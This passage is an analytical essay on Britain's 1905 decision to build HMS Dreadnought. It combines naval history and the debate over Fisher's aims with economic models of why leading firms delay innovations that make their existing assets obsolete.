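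The two accounts differ on how dangerous these years were, but agree that Britain started after France, spent several years and a great deal of money catching up, and ended ahead. It had the time because its wooden fleet was still strong and France was not planning to attack.

### Whether the policy would still have worked in 1905

A country that lets a rival build first needs warning of what the rival is building. In the 1850s the French hid very little. A British attaché saw the *Gloire* under construction at Toulon, and the Admiralty obtained detailed drawings of new French ships. Germany was less open, but the Reichstag had to vote money for every large ship, and a British attaché toured the German yards in 1906. The Admiralty might not have learned the number of guns for a time, but it would almost certainly have known about the ship.

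A leader that waits also has to build fast enough. Designing the *Dreadnought* took about nine months, and British yards usually needed about 28 months to build a dreadnought or battlecruiser after laying the keel. If Britain had begun designing only on the day a German yard laid a keel, its reply would have taken about 37 months at the usual pace. The *Nassau* took about 27 months and later German ships a median of 33, so Britain would have finished four to ten months late. With a design already prepared, as in 1858, it would have finished at about the same time as Germany or somewhat earlier. If Britain had rushed the work as it did with the *Dreadnought*, it could have designed and built the ship in less than two years.

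Building one ship quickly is easier than building four quickly. Sir William White, the former head of warship design, complained in 1906 that the *Dreadnought*'s schedule had disrupted other work in the dockyards and that Britain could not repeat that pace. But after the naval scare of 1909, British yards started large ships faster than the Admiralty had thought possible.

Britain's older battleships would have protected it until its own dreadnoughts were ready, as its wooden fleet did in 1860. Germany completed its first four dreadnoughts and its first battlecruiser within about a year, and at a *d* of 0.71 those five ships were worth seven pre-dreadnoughts. Britain led Germany by more than seven older battleships, so it could have replied a few months late without risking defeat, unless long-range gunnery had improved much faster than it did.

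The greatest weakness of a policy of waiting was political, because it works only if the government pays for a response as soon as it needs one. Palmerston did, over Gladstone's objections. The Liberals who took office in December 1905 wanted to cut naval spending, and sharply increased their orders only after the scare of 1909. If they had faced a foreign dreadnought in 1907 with none of their own, they might have reacted at once or spent a year arguing about whether the new design was any good. On the whole, though, the conditions that made the old policy work still held in 1905, with a thinner margin than in 1858.

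### What Britain would have built in the meantime

Brooks's alternative was to develop the pre-dreadnought another step. He argued that this would have left Britain just as secure and delayed the next round of the race, which was in Britain's interest.

Ross replies that Brooks focuses on the wrong ship and hardly mentions the *Invincible*-class battlecruisers, which were also in the 1905–06 programme and had turbines and 12-inch guns. Ross sees no point in building more *Lord Nelsons* with those ships on order, because their slow speed would have been as obvious next to an *Invincible* as next to the *Dreadnought*. The navy would also have learned nothing new from building them.

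This argument works against a plan to cancel the *Dreadnought* alone. The first of the *Invincible*-class battlecruisers was ready for trials in the autumn of 1908, so foreign navies would have seen the new guns and engines within two years anyway. The argument is weaker against a plan to delay both types. Hiding the new technology would have required giving up the *Invincibles* too, and Ross does not show that Britain needed them in 1908. His better point is that no navy had put turbines in a battleship, so a follower that had never tried them would have had to guess when designing its reply. However, Britain could have tested turbines in smaller ships without revealing the arrangement of the guns.

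Ross also considers whether Britain could have stopped building battleships while it tried out the battlecruisers. He thinks it was far enough ahead to do so, but that the idea was politically hopeless. Dropping a single ship from the 1906 programme caused an outcry in both houses of Parliament. A halt would also have hurt the shipyards, which depended on regular orders to keep their workers and machinery. Britain would then have lost some of the building speed it needed to catch up with a rival that moved first.

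So Britain would have had to order something, most likely more *Lord Nelsons*. Lord Brassey estimated that these cost about £1.5 million each, or £6 million for four. That would have bought about 3.6 ships at the *Dreadnought*'s official price of £1.68 million. At a *d* of 0.71, four *Lord Nelsons* are worth 2.8 dreadnoughts, so Britain would have lost the equivalent of roughly three quarters of a dreadnought for each year it waited. At medium range, where the *Lord Nelsons*' 9.2-inch guns could hit, their *d* was about 0.88 and the loss almost disappears. White thought that the official price left out parts paid for in earlier budgets, which would make the loss smaller still. These sums ignore speed, but they suggest that the third premise is roughly right and that one or two more years of pre-dreadnoughts would not have wasted much money.

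The benefit of waiting is less clear. Britain ordered the *Warrior* fourteen months after France laid the *Gloire*'s keel. If it had followed the *Satsuma* after the same interval, it would have started its first dreadnought in July 1906, only nine months later than it did. If it had waited for the *South Carolina*, it would have started in February 1908, a delay of two years and four months. Either way, Britain's old ships would eventually have lost the same share of their value, as would any more it built while waiting.

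The extra years of full value would also have come when Britain needed them least. Germany had no finished dreadnoughts until October 1909, and until then Britain's lead in usable battleships was as large as ever. The dangerous period was 1911 and 1912, when Germany came closest to Britain in finished dreadnoughts and battlecruisers. If waiting had pushed all of this back by two years, and both countries had then built exactly as they did, Britain's low point of October 1912 would have fallen in October 1914, two months into the war. The two governments would not have repeated every decision two years late, and Britain would have had more pre-dreadnoughts, still fairly new, to set against the German ships. But a delay helps only if the leader is better placed when the change arrives. There is no evidence in the record that Britain would have been, and its proportional lead in older battleships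 was already shrinking.

Brooks could reply that delay was worthwhile in itself. A slower race might have given diplomacy more time, and if Germany had not felt obliged to respond to *Dreadnought*, Tirpitz might have had a weaker case in the Reichstag. That is possible, but the Navy Laws had already committed Germany to a large number of battleships of whatever type was current, and Britain's new ship made each of them more expensive.

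### What Fisher wanted from the ship

All this treats the *Dreadnought* as a move in a battleship race. Historians have long argued over whether Fisher saw it that way, and how we judge his decision depends on the answer. Fisher is partly to blame for the disagreement. In a paper of May 1904 he asked what use battleships were "as we have hitherto known them", and answered "NONE!" Yet the same paper included a battleship among the four types of vessel he wanted to build, on the grounds that its speed and guns really made it an armoured cruiser.

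Marder believed that Fisher was preparing for Germany, and Matthew Seligmann has defended a version of this view with new evidence. His 2008 article "New Weapons for New Targets" linked both the *Dreadnought* and the *Invincible* to the German threat, and he has argued elsewhere that the Admiralty wanted fast battlecruisers partly to catch German liners converted into commerce raiders. If Germany was the target, Fisher should be judged by what happened to the balance with Germany. Herwig thinks he succeeded by that measure, because the new ships and Fisher's other reforms "effectively blunted" the German challenge. But Brooks's evidence is also most damaging to Fisher on this reading, because he would have been using a revolutionary ship against a country that had no such ship in preparation, and giving it a reason to build one.

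Jon Sumida's 1989 work starts instead with the navy's budget, which by about 1904 was approaching the limit of what British governments thought they could spend. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, told the admirals to work out how much victory they could get for each pound rather than how to fund an ideal plan. In Sumida's account, Fisher's answer was the battlecruiser, which would be fast enough to reach distant waters and could do without thick armour because it would hit enemies from beyond their effective range. Hitting them at that distance depended on equipment to predict where a moving target would be when the shells landed, which the inventor Arthur Pollen was still developing.

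In 1991, Fairbanks agreed that the battlecruiser came first but emphasised guns and ammunition more. France had built fast armoured cruisers to attack British trade. Britain had to match them with cruisers that had become as large and expensive as battleships, while also meeting the two-power standard. Fisher hoped to merge the two kinds of ship and to save money by using fewer types of gun. Fairbanks considered the *Dreadnought* a by-product of an "aborted" revolution that the *Invincible* should have led.

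On either of these readings, waiting would not have achieved what Fisher wanted. Keeping the lead in pre-dreadnoughts meant keeping a fleet structure that he thought Britain could no longer afford, with one set of ships for home waters, another for chasing raiders and scores of old cruisers scattered around the empire. He would have considered the plan a success if Britain had stayed dominant for less money, whatever happened to the ratio of battleships. By that standard the *Dreadnought* did not do much harm at first, since naval spending fell until 1908. The later battleship race brought the kind of spending he had hoped to avoid.

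Nicholas Lambert argued in a 1999 book that Fisher had decided torpedoes made the waters around Britain too dangerous for any battle fleet, British or foreign. In Lambert's account, Fisher therefore planned to guard the coast against invasion with submarines and small torpedo craft, and to protect the empire and its trade with squadrons of battlecruisers. If Fisher was right about torpedoes, all battleships, including dreadnoughts, were losing value in the North Sea. Britain's lead in battleships was then worth less whether or not it waited, and Germany's dreadnoughts mattered less too. But the Admiralty never fully adopted the plan. It kept comparing its strength with Germany's in capital ships, so Fisher's intentions did not change the effects of the race.

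Sumida and Lambert have attracted strong criticism. They argue that France and Russia worried the Admiralty more than Germany did before 1906. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* objects that they reached this view largely by playing down Germany, without re-examining what the Admiralty thought of the French and Russian fleets. Reports by the Admiralty's intelligence officers show that it had a low opinion of both fleets, which left it free to worry about Germany. Christopher Bell challenged a different claim, that under Churchill the Admiralty was about to put Fisher's submarine plan into practice. Lambert replied in 2012, and Capet lists Bell's 2013 answer, "On Standards and Scholarship".

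The historian Kate Epstein defends Sumida and Lambert. She points out that Marder gathered his main evidence on the period in only four weeks at the Admiralty's record office in 1938, where he could not freely choose which files to see and had to use vague citations. Sumida and Lambert worked for much longer and in many more archives, so she thinks it is a mistake to look for a compromise between their account and Marder's. This is a good reason to distrust Marder's claims when they rest on his work alone. But it does not refute the newer critics, who have also used the Admiralty's records, and it is hard to see how Marder's methods could account for the low opinion of the French and Russian fleets in those records.

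Fisher may well have wanted several of these things at once. The case for economy and battlecruisers seems strong, since battlecruisers made up most of the 1905–06 programme, but that does not mean he was indifferent to Germany. Little forced him to choose between his aims. The navy had no staff or war college to study such questions when he joined the Admiralty's board in 1902, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Admiral Sir John Fisher* (1942), and he filled his later committees with his own supporters. This fits Brooks's complaint that nobody had thought the policy through.

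Ross explains the odd programme by treating the *Dreadnought* as a demonstration. Fisher knew that politicians and most of the navy would not give up battleships at once, so he used one to prove that turbines and guns of a single calibre worked, as a step towards the battlecruiser. The choice of yard may also have mattered. The navy's own chief designer had drawn up the *Dreadnought*, and it could be built at Portsmouth, a dockyard that Fisher knew well and could hurry along. He had less control over Armstrong-Whitworth, the private company that designed the *Invincible*. Ross admits that much of this is inference, since Fisher left no clear explanation of why he gave priority to the type of ship he wanted to replace.

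If Ross is right, the mistake was to rush and publicise the *Dreadnought*. It was at sea about two years before the first battlecruiser, and the Admiralty had to keep ordering large ships in the meantime. The *Dreadnought* was already a spectacular success, while the three battlecruisers were expensive and untried. In January 1906 Fisher's own committee recommended that all the armoured ships of the next programme should be dreadnoughts. It reasoned that with Russia beaten, the remaining threat was Germany, which was building battleships and had little power to attack trade across the world. Fisher had praised the *Dreadnought* so loudly that he was in no position to overrule the committee.

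Building *Dreadnought* more slowly might have avoided this. At the usual pace, Portsmouth would have finished the ship early in 1908, only months before the first battlecruiser, and the navy could have compared the two. But the navy would also have had to place its orders for 1906 and 1907 before trying either ship, and Germany would have had over a year longer to learn of the British plans before any of the new ships was ready.

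## When a leader gains by making its own assets obsolete

Economists have studied a similar choice in business since the 1960s. A dominant firm can develop a better product or a cheaper way to make its current one, but the new profits would replace profits it already earns. Three well-known models of this choice reach different conclusions, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what would happen if the firm did nothing.

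### Arrow's replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist with an outside inventor who could license a cheaper production method to many competing firms. If the monopolist earns *P* with the old method and would earn *P*′ with the new one, it gains only *P*′ − *P* from the invention. The outsider can gain as much as *P*′ because it has no old profit to lose. According to Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, the economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect.

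If the improvement is small, the outsider can't collect the full monopoly profit, because customers would go back to the old method if the licence were too expensive. Arrow showed that the outsider still gains more than the monopolist. In the invented example below, customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and the old method costs 60 a unit. A monopolist using that method would charge 80, sell 20 units and earn 400.

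| Unit cost with the new method | Monopolist's gain | Outsider's gain | Outsider's gain divided by monopolist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.2 |

At a cost of 40, the monopolist would charge 70 and earn 900, which is 500 more than before. The outsider has to keep the price at 60 and earns 20 on each of 40 units, or 800. At a cost of 10, the best monopoly price is 55, which is below the old cost of 60, so the old method no longer limits what the inventor can charge. Arrow called such an invention drastic. The outsider then gains 400 more than the monopolist, which equals the old profit and is the largest this difference can be. The replacement effect therefore matters proportionally less for bigger inventions.

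Arrow assumed that the inventor controls all use of the invention and that only the monopolist can invent in the monopolist's market. He added that, for his purposes, a temporary monopoly open to newcomers with their own innovations was closer to competition than to monopoly. So his result doesn't cover a leader whose rivals might also invent.

The effect also weakens if the old product keeps some value beside the new one. In the market that *Product Innovation Incentives* describes, a monopolist can sell both products to different customers, and may then have more reason to innovate than a competitive firm. Britain's older battleships likewise kept some of their value, because the navy could still use them in the Mediterranean while the dreadnoughts stayed at home.

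### What changes if a rival might innovate

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what the monopolist should do if a challenger could win the patent instead. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes their model as an auction in which the firm willing to spend the most on research is certain to get the patent. The incumbent makes a profit of *V* if it wins and stays a monopolist. If the challenger wins, the two firms share the market, and the incumbent earns *I* and the challenger *C*.

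The incumbent will pay up to *V* − *I* for the patent, and the challenger will pay up to *C*. Two competing firms usually earn less together than a monopolist would, so *V* > *I* + *C*, or *V* − *I* > *C*. The incumbent therefore outbids the challenger and keeps its monopoly.

In the example with a new cost of 40, an incumbent that wins the patent earns 900. If it loses, the challenger undercuts it and earns 800, while the incumbent earns nothing. Winning is therefore worth 900 to the incumbent, compared with 500 in Arrow's version. The invention is the same, but the old profit of 400 is no longer subtracted because the incumbent will lose it whether or not it wins the patent. With a new cost of 10, each firm would earn 2,025 by winning and nothing by losing, so both have the same incentive to win.

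The result depends on several conditions listed in Gilbert's later survey, including that the higher spender is nearly certain to win and that the patent is the challenger's only way into the market. Vickers works out what happens if there are several ways in. Suppose a monopoly is worth 36 and each of two equal competitors would earn 16. The incumbent would pay up to 20 to keep a challenger out, and the challenger would pay up to 16 to get in. If either of two patents would let the challenger in, the incumbent has to buy both at 16 each. That costs 32, more than the 20 it would gain, so it does better to share the market.

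Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if the two firms can sell patent rights to each other, whichever is better at research will always win the race. Vickers thinks the original result still holds in most cases, because competition law would usually block a sale that restored a monopoly.

### Reinganum and uncertain success

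Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that spending more on research improves a firm's chances but guarantees nothing. In her model, the incumbent chooses a rate of success *x* and the challenger a rate *y*, both per year, and they pay research costs of *k*(*x*) and *k*(*y*) a year. The invention is drastic and worth *V* to whoever makes it first. Until then the incumbent earns *π* a year from the old product. With a discount rate of *r*, being in the race is worth:

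- (*xV* + *π* − *k*(*x*)) / (*x* + *y* + *r*) to the incumbent;
- (*yV* − *k*(*y*)) / (*x* + *y* + *r*) to the challenger.

Each firm increases its effort until the cost of a little more effort equals *V* minus the value of still being in the race. Staying in the race is worth more to the incumbent, because it collects *π* for as long as nobody succeeds. It therefore gains less from ending the race and chooses a lower rate than the challenger.

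For example, let *V* be 100, *π* be 5, *r* be 10% and research cost 1,000*x*² a year. The incumbent then chooses a rate of about 2.9% a year and the challenger about 4.3%, so the challenger succeeds first about 59% of the time.

If the invention is not drastic, the incumbent also has Gilbert and Newbery's reason to keep the challenger out, and either motive can be the stronger one. Gilbert reports that when the old product is a close substitute for the new one, one can easily construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as the challenger.

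Reinganum attributed the difference between her result and Gilbert and Newbery's to uncertainty. Vickers thinks she overstated this, because the models also differ in who moves first. Reinganum's firms choose their efforts at the same time, while Gilbert and Newbery's auction in effect lets the incumbent commit first. In their reply, Gilbert and Newbery showed that the challenger could be more likely to win even without uncertainty about research, if the firms chose simultaneously. *Innovation by Leaders*, by Etro, finds that if anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit first, the incumbent invests more than any outsider.

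So it matters a good deal whether a leader can commit to a programme in advance. Britain could do this only partly, because Parliament voted the money each year. A new government cut the programme within months of taking office.

### A threshold for a leading navy

A short calculation combines these arguments. Suppose, with invented values, that Britain's lead is worth 10 if nobody builds the new type of ship, 6 if Britain builds it first and 2 if the rival does. Let *p* be the chance that the rival builds first if Britain waits. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*, on average. Building first is worth 6, so Britain should build if *p* is more than one half.

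Arrow's argument applies when *p* is 0 and the leader compares 6 with 10. Gilbert and Newbery's applies when *p* is 1 and the leader compares 6 with 2. In most real decisions, *p* is between 0 and 1.

More generally, let *E* be the early loss, which is what the leader gives up by building a ship that nobody else would have built (here 10 − 6 = 4). Let *L* be the late loss, which is the further amount it loses if the rival builds first (here 6 − 2 = 4). The leader should build first if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*E*, or equivalently if *p* > *E*/(*E* + *L*).

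This *p* is the chance that the rival would have moved if the leader had waited. The dreadnoughts that Germany began in 1907 are poor evidence of *p* because German designers were responding to a British ship. They are better evidence of how much of its lead Britain kept after moving first.

The threshold shifts as the values change:

| Situation | Nobody moves | Leader moves first | Rival moves first | Threshold for *p* |
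|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| Head start adds 1 for the leader | 10 | 7 | 2 | 38% |
| Leader can reply quickly to a rival | 10 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Both head start and quick reply | 10 | 7 | 4 | 50% |
| Leader's move speeds up the rival | 10 | 4 | 2 | 75% |

A head start lowers the threshold because the leader keeps more of its advantage if it moves, while the ability to reply quickly raises the threshold because being second does less harm. If the leader could reply so fast that being second did no harm, *L* would be zero and the leader would have no reason to go first, even if it knew the rival was about to. Good shipyards can help with both, so fast building alone doesn't justify either policy. In the table, the two effects happen to cancel out.

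A leader needs a higher *p* to justify moving if the move makes its rival build faster. Only ships that the rival would not otherwise have built count, so the battleships already provided for in Germany's Navy Laws do not. Germany's faster building in 1908 might be partly due to the *Dreadnought*.

A change in how much value the old ships lose raises or lowers *E* and *L* together, so it need not move the threshold. If *E* and *L* were both 1 instead of 4, the threshold would still be one half. Evidence that the *Dreadnought* devalued the old fleet therefore shows that the decision was important, but not that it was wrong.

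### When the rival will move eventually

A single probability also leaves out timing. Suppose the values in the example are yearly, the rival has a constant chance *h* of moving in any year, and the leader discounts future years at a rate *r*. Moving at once is worth 6/*r*, and waiting is worth (10 + 2*h*/*r*)/(*r* + *h*). Moving is better in this example if *h* is greater than *r*, and in general if *hL* > *rE*.

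At a discount rate of 5%, waiting is worth about 129 if *h* is 4% and 93 if *h* is 10%, while moving at once is worth 120 in both cases. When *h* is 4%, the leader does better by waiting, even though the rival will eventually build the ship, after 25 years on average. A leader can therefore be right to delay introducing a new weapon even if it believes the weapon is inevitable.

If the leader can tell when a rival is about to move, it does better to act just before the rival than to move now or wait indefinitely. In Vickers's interpretation of Gilbert and Newbery, the incumbent patents the invention just before the challenger could profitably do so. A navy could prepare a design, watch foreign yards and order the ship when a rival seemed ready to start. The Admiralty handled ironclads in much this way in 1858, except that it began after France did.

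For Britain in 1905, the calculation leans towards waiting. *p* and *L* were both low for Germany, and *L* was also low for the United States and Japan, which were more likely to build first. But *E* also seems to have been fairly small, since the old ships kept much of their value, so Britain could not have gained or lost very much by either choice.

### Relative strength instead of profit

Firms want profit, and an invention can increase the total profit in a market. Two rival navies mainly want to be stronger than each other, so one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. The replacement effect is therefore stronger for navies than for firms. Arrow's monopolist always gains something from a cheaper method, though less than an outsider would. In the naval example, a leader that builds a ship nobody else was going to build ends up 4 worse off. It would refuse the new design even for free,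 and would pay to stop anyone else from having it.

Gilbert and Newbery's main inequality doesn't hold when one navy's gain is exactly the other's loss. In their model, the incumbent outbids the challenger because competition between the two would destroy some of the profit. Between the navies, no value is destroyed in this way. In the example, the leader and the rival each gain 4 by being first instead of second, so they have the same reason to win a race once it has started. But they disagree about whether to have one, because the rival gains from the new ship even when the leader builds it first.

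They are still right that a leader should judge a first move against what would happen otherwise. If a rival is about to devalue the leader's existing fleet, the value of that fleet is no reason to hold back.

In *Sea Power*, Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017) built a model of relative strength in which two states compete at sea for control of trade. They conclude that the two sides' naval spending converges as warships become more powerful and more expensive. If so, a leader that introduces a larger and costlier type could lose part of its lead as well as the value of its old ships. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and its early statistical results mostly concern how trade affects naval building. Britain's proportional lead over Germany was also much the same in 1913 as just before the *Dreadnought*, at least by Skold's broad count of large warships.

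Both countries also have to pay for the ships, so the contest is not purely one of relative strength. Both can therefore gain from an agreement, much as Salant's firms can gain by trading patents, although Britain and Germany failed to reach one in 1909.

### Weapons without patents

In all three models, the winner gets the sole right to use the invention. No government could get such a right over a type of battleship, so building dreadnoughts first could give Britain a head start but could not keep Germany from building them too.

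Gilbert notes that a firm can sometimes have a monopoly in practice without a patent. If two firms with the same new method would compete until neither made a profit, the second has no reason to pay for developing it. Navies don't have this protection, because a country that copies its rival's ship regains some of its relative strength and so usually has good reason to copy.

The lack of patents also makes it harder to suppress an invention. An incumbent firm can keep a challenger out by buying a patent and leaving it unused. The Admiralty tried something similar with submarines, which weaker navies could use as a cheap defence against Britain's surface fleet. *America Needs a New ‘Dreadnought Strategy’* (Blanken et al., 2017) quotes a 1901 memorandum by Sir Arthur Wilson, the admiral in charge of the navy's equipment. Around 1879 the navy had tested a well-designed submarine, found it practicable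 and given the inventor no further encouragement. It treated later designs much the same way, and Wilson believed this had delayed the submarine by about twenty years.

H. O. Arnold-Forster, a politician at the Admiralty, agreed in 1901 that the policy had been right but thought it was no longer possible. He proposed "unostentatious progress" instead, and by the start of the First World War Britain had more submarines than Germany. Blanken's article concludes that a leader should push new technology when competition is intense and hold it back otherwise, as the threshold implies when *p* rises. The case is weaker evidence that holding back works, because Wilson was assessing his own department's policy and inventors abroad may not have needed British encouragement.

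### One innovation after another

A navy that introduces a new type of ship also has to think about the one after it. In 1985 Reinganum extended her model to a series of inventions, each making the last one worthless. As Gilbert summarises it, the current leader always invests less than each of its challengers, so it is likely to lose its place at the next step. In *Dynamic Investment Strategies and Leadership in Product Innovation* (2017), Dawid, Keoula and colleagues similarly find that the firm with the larger share of an established market is less likely to innovate first.

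Other models of a series of innovations give different answers. In Vickers's model, fierce competition between firms tends to make the leader increasingly dominant, while milder competition lets the lead pass back and forth. The naval record is also mixed. France, the weaker rival, went first with steam battleships and ironclads, as Reinganum's model would predict, but Britain went first with the *Dreadnought* and the *Orion*.

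The *Orion* is less puzzling given how few ships of the dreadnought generation Britain had to make obsolete. The early loss *E* depends on the size of the leader's stock of the type it is about to replace. By the end of 1909 Britain had finished only eight dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, compared with around fifty modern battleships in 1905. A leader that has just gone through one reset therefore has less reason to avoid the next, though it should become more reluctant as its new fleet grows.

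Reinganum also assumed that past research does not improve a firm's present chances of success. If it does, a leader can build an advantage that rivals find hard to overcome. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examined when a small head start is enough to make a rival give up and when the rival can still leapfrog the leader. According to Gilbert's survey, the rival gives up most readily if research is certain to succeed once a firm has done enough of it. If success is uncertain at each stage, a firm that is behind has a reason to continue. In some later models, it works harder than the leader, which can rely on what it already knows.

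Germany did not give up either. Tirpitz aimed for two-thirds of British strength, so Germany never needed to come first, whereas a firm that comes second in a patent race may get nothing for its money.

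## What lets a leader stay ahead in the new generation

As the old ships lose value, the balance between two navies comes to depend on how fast each builds new ones and how long the leader has the new type to itself. A navy with a large fleet usually has large factories and experienced workers, but these help only if the new type needs similar skills. The length of the leader's head start depends on how quickly rivals can copy the design and learn to use it.

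### Which British assets kept their value

In a 1986 article, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson divided major technological breakthroughs into those that enhance the competence of established firms and those that destroy it (summarised in AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*). A competence-enhancing breakthrough greatly improves a product or process but builds on what firms already know. A competence-destroying one requires different skills and makes the old ones nearly worthless.

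"Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments" (1986) examines American airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers from the beginning of each industry to 1980. In cement, the rotary kiln made the skills of people who ran the older vertical kilns obsolete, while later and larger rotary kilns built on skills the industry already had. Existing firms generally introduced the breakthroughs that built on existing skills, and their industries became more stable afterwards. Industries became more turbulent after breakthroughs that made existing skills obsolete, which newcomers generally introduced. Firms that adopted a breakthrough early grew faster than the rest. However, the three industries had only a handful of breakthroughs, and it is easier to tell whether a change made a firm's skills obsolete once you know what happened to the firm.

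More recent evidence supports the idea that technology often advances in jumps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) examined about 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. In the 29 performance measures it studied most closely, 78% of the episodes of large improvement lasted a single year. For the typical measure, only about 1.5% of products came within 25% of the best available performance, so older and weaker products stayed on sale, much as old battleships stayed in service.

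The *Dreadnought* was mostly competence-enhancing for Britain:

| British asset in 1905 | What happened to its value |
|---|---|
| Finished pre-dreadnoughts | Fell, to perhaps 0.7 to 0.9 of a dreadnought each |
| Factories for 12-inch guns and turrets | Rose, since each ship now needed more of them |
| Factories for medium guns | Fell for battleships, though cruisers still used such guns |
| Shipyards | Mostly kept, except for slips and docks that were too small |
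| Makers of large piston engines | Fell as turbines spread |
| Makers of turbines | Rose |
| Officers and crews | Mostly kept, though long-range gunnery needed new training |
| Tax revenue and credit | Kept |

The engines were the clearest break with the past. But Charles Parsons, who had developed the marine steam turbine, was British, and his company had already supplied turbines for smaller warships and passenger steamers. So Britain already had the new skill when its old one lost its value. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two breakthroughs in cancer drug research, argues that predicting how an established firm will do requires knowing whether it can get the new skills as well as whether its old ones have lost their value.

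Spending money on the new technology may not be enough to acquire those skills. AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation* describes Rebecca Henderson's study of companies that made alignment equipment for printing circuits on silicon chips. The established companies invested heavily in new generations of equipment but got less out of their research than newcomers did, because they were organised around the older machines. The Admiralty had less of this trouble, since a dreadnought did the same job as its predecessors and sailed under the same officers.

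This explains why Britain could build dreadnoughts well, but not why it built more of them than Germany. In Germany, Krupp's experience with guns and armour also carried over to the new ships. A competence-enhancing change protects all established builders from newcomers, but it favours one of them over another only if that one has more of the relevant skills. Britain's advantage was mainly in capacity. It had enough yards and gun factories to begin ten capital ships in a year once the government paid for them.

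A country with good ideas could still fall behind if it lacked the right industries. *Engines of power*, a study of how armed forces adopt general-purpose technologies such as electricity, gives the example of Russia. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit the wider shift to electricity, in which Britain was a leader.

### Veblen's penalty and the leapfrogging model

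Some economists have argued that experience with the old technology can harm a leader. In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen wrote that Britain was paying a penalty for having taken the lead in industry. His best-known example was the railways. Larger goods wagons would have been cheaper to run than Britain's small ones, but they didn't fit the existing tracks, stations and loading yards. Replacing one part of the system alone did not pay, because all the parts had to work together. Germany had borrowed British methods later, so it could build on a larger scale from the start.

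Veblen's penalty falls on whoever has equipment that the new product doesn't fit. Britain's navy bore a little of it. Jellicoe complained after the war that the width of existing docks had kept British dreadnoughts narrower than German ones. The *Dreadnought* was 82 feet wide and the *Nassau* about 88. But Germany, the follower, bore more of the penalty, because its slips and the Kiel Canal, opened only in 1895, were too small for the new ships.

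Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, offer an explanation based on wages. In their model, two countries called Britain and the United States have equal workforces that are equally good at producing food. In manufacturing, a country's workers become more productive the more they have made, and what they learn stays in that country. Britain begins with a large lead, so it makes all the manufactured goods and the United States grows all the food. If consumers spend a share *μ* of their income on manufactured goods, British wages are *μ*/(1 − *μ*) times American ones, or 1.5 times when *μ* is 60%.

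A new manufacturing method then appears that will eventually be better, but nobody has practised it yet. Suppose a British worker makes 10 units a day with the old method and would make 8 with the new one. British firms have no reason to switch. American workers would also make 8 with the new method, but their wage is 1 and the British wage is 1.5. A unit therefore costs 1/8, or 0.125, in the United States with the new method and 1.5/10, or 0.15, in Britain with the old one, so American firms start manufacturing. In general, they do so if the new method's starting productivity divided by the leader's productivity with the old method exceeds (1 − *μ*)/*μ*, which is two thirds here.

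Competition immediately brings the British wage down to 1.25 times the American one. American workers then improve quickly because they have just started using the new method, while British workers have little left to learn about the old one. Americans overtake Britain once they make more than 10 units a day, and the next new method can reverse the positions again.

Each British firm in this account acts sensibly in keeping the old method, because a firm that switched early would bear the losses while every other British firm shared in what it learned. In the replacement effect, by contrast, a single leader protects its own profits. Brezis and her co-authors note that a well-informed government could improve the outcome by paying firms to adopt the new method before it was competitive.

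They give four conditions for a leader to be overtaken in this way, and Britain clearly met only one in 1906:

- **A large gap in wages.** British wages were higher than German ones, but British yards still built warships faster and more cheaply.
- **A new technology that at first looks worse to experienced producers.** The *Dreadnought* was better than existing battleships from its first day in service.
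- **Old experience that is of little use.** Most of Britain's skills carried over.
- **Much more room for improvement in the new technology.** Britain met this one, since super-dreadnoughts soon followed.

The Admiralty was also the only British buyer of warships, so it could pay for early experiments with turbines and use the results in every later ship. It therefore did not face the problem that stops firms in the model from switching.

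Leadership can also change hands without a breakthrough from outside. *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015) presents a model in which two countries learn from their own and each other's innovations. If knowledge crosses borders reasonably efficiently, the lead may pass back and forth indefinitely. How easily knowledge about weapons crosses borders is disputed.

### Whether copying has become harder

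International relations scholars have often assumed that a follower has an advantage because it can copy what works and avoid the leader's mistakes. China-US Focus similarly argues that China could save money by imitating American weapons and then build them faster and in larger numbers. Gilli and Gilli argue that followers had this advantage in 1906 but have much less of it now.

They give two reasons. Modern weapons have so many parts, built to such fine tolerances, that a country needs an advanced and specialised industry to use even stolen designs. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people have it from experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States forgot how to make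 a material for its nuclear warheads after most of the staff left. Relearning it took ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli compare German dreadnoughts with the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. The German navy had limited access to British technology and had neglected turbines and long-range gunnery, yet it caught up within a few years. By 1910 or 1911, German firms without foreign partners were making good turbines. The navy tested its rangefinding equipment against a leading British model in 1907 and found the two similar, and by 1915 its fire control was in some respects better than Britain's. At Jutland, in the count that Gilli and Gilli use, 2.45% of British heavy shells hit, compared with 2.3% of German ones.

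China had many more advantages, including foreign partners, Russian engineers, the wreckage of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that Serbia had shot down in 1999, and about fifty terabytes of data its hackers had taken from American servers. It began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017. The aircraft still lacked the engines its designers had planned, although China had spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Its shape also made it easier to detect than the American F-22.

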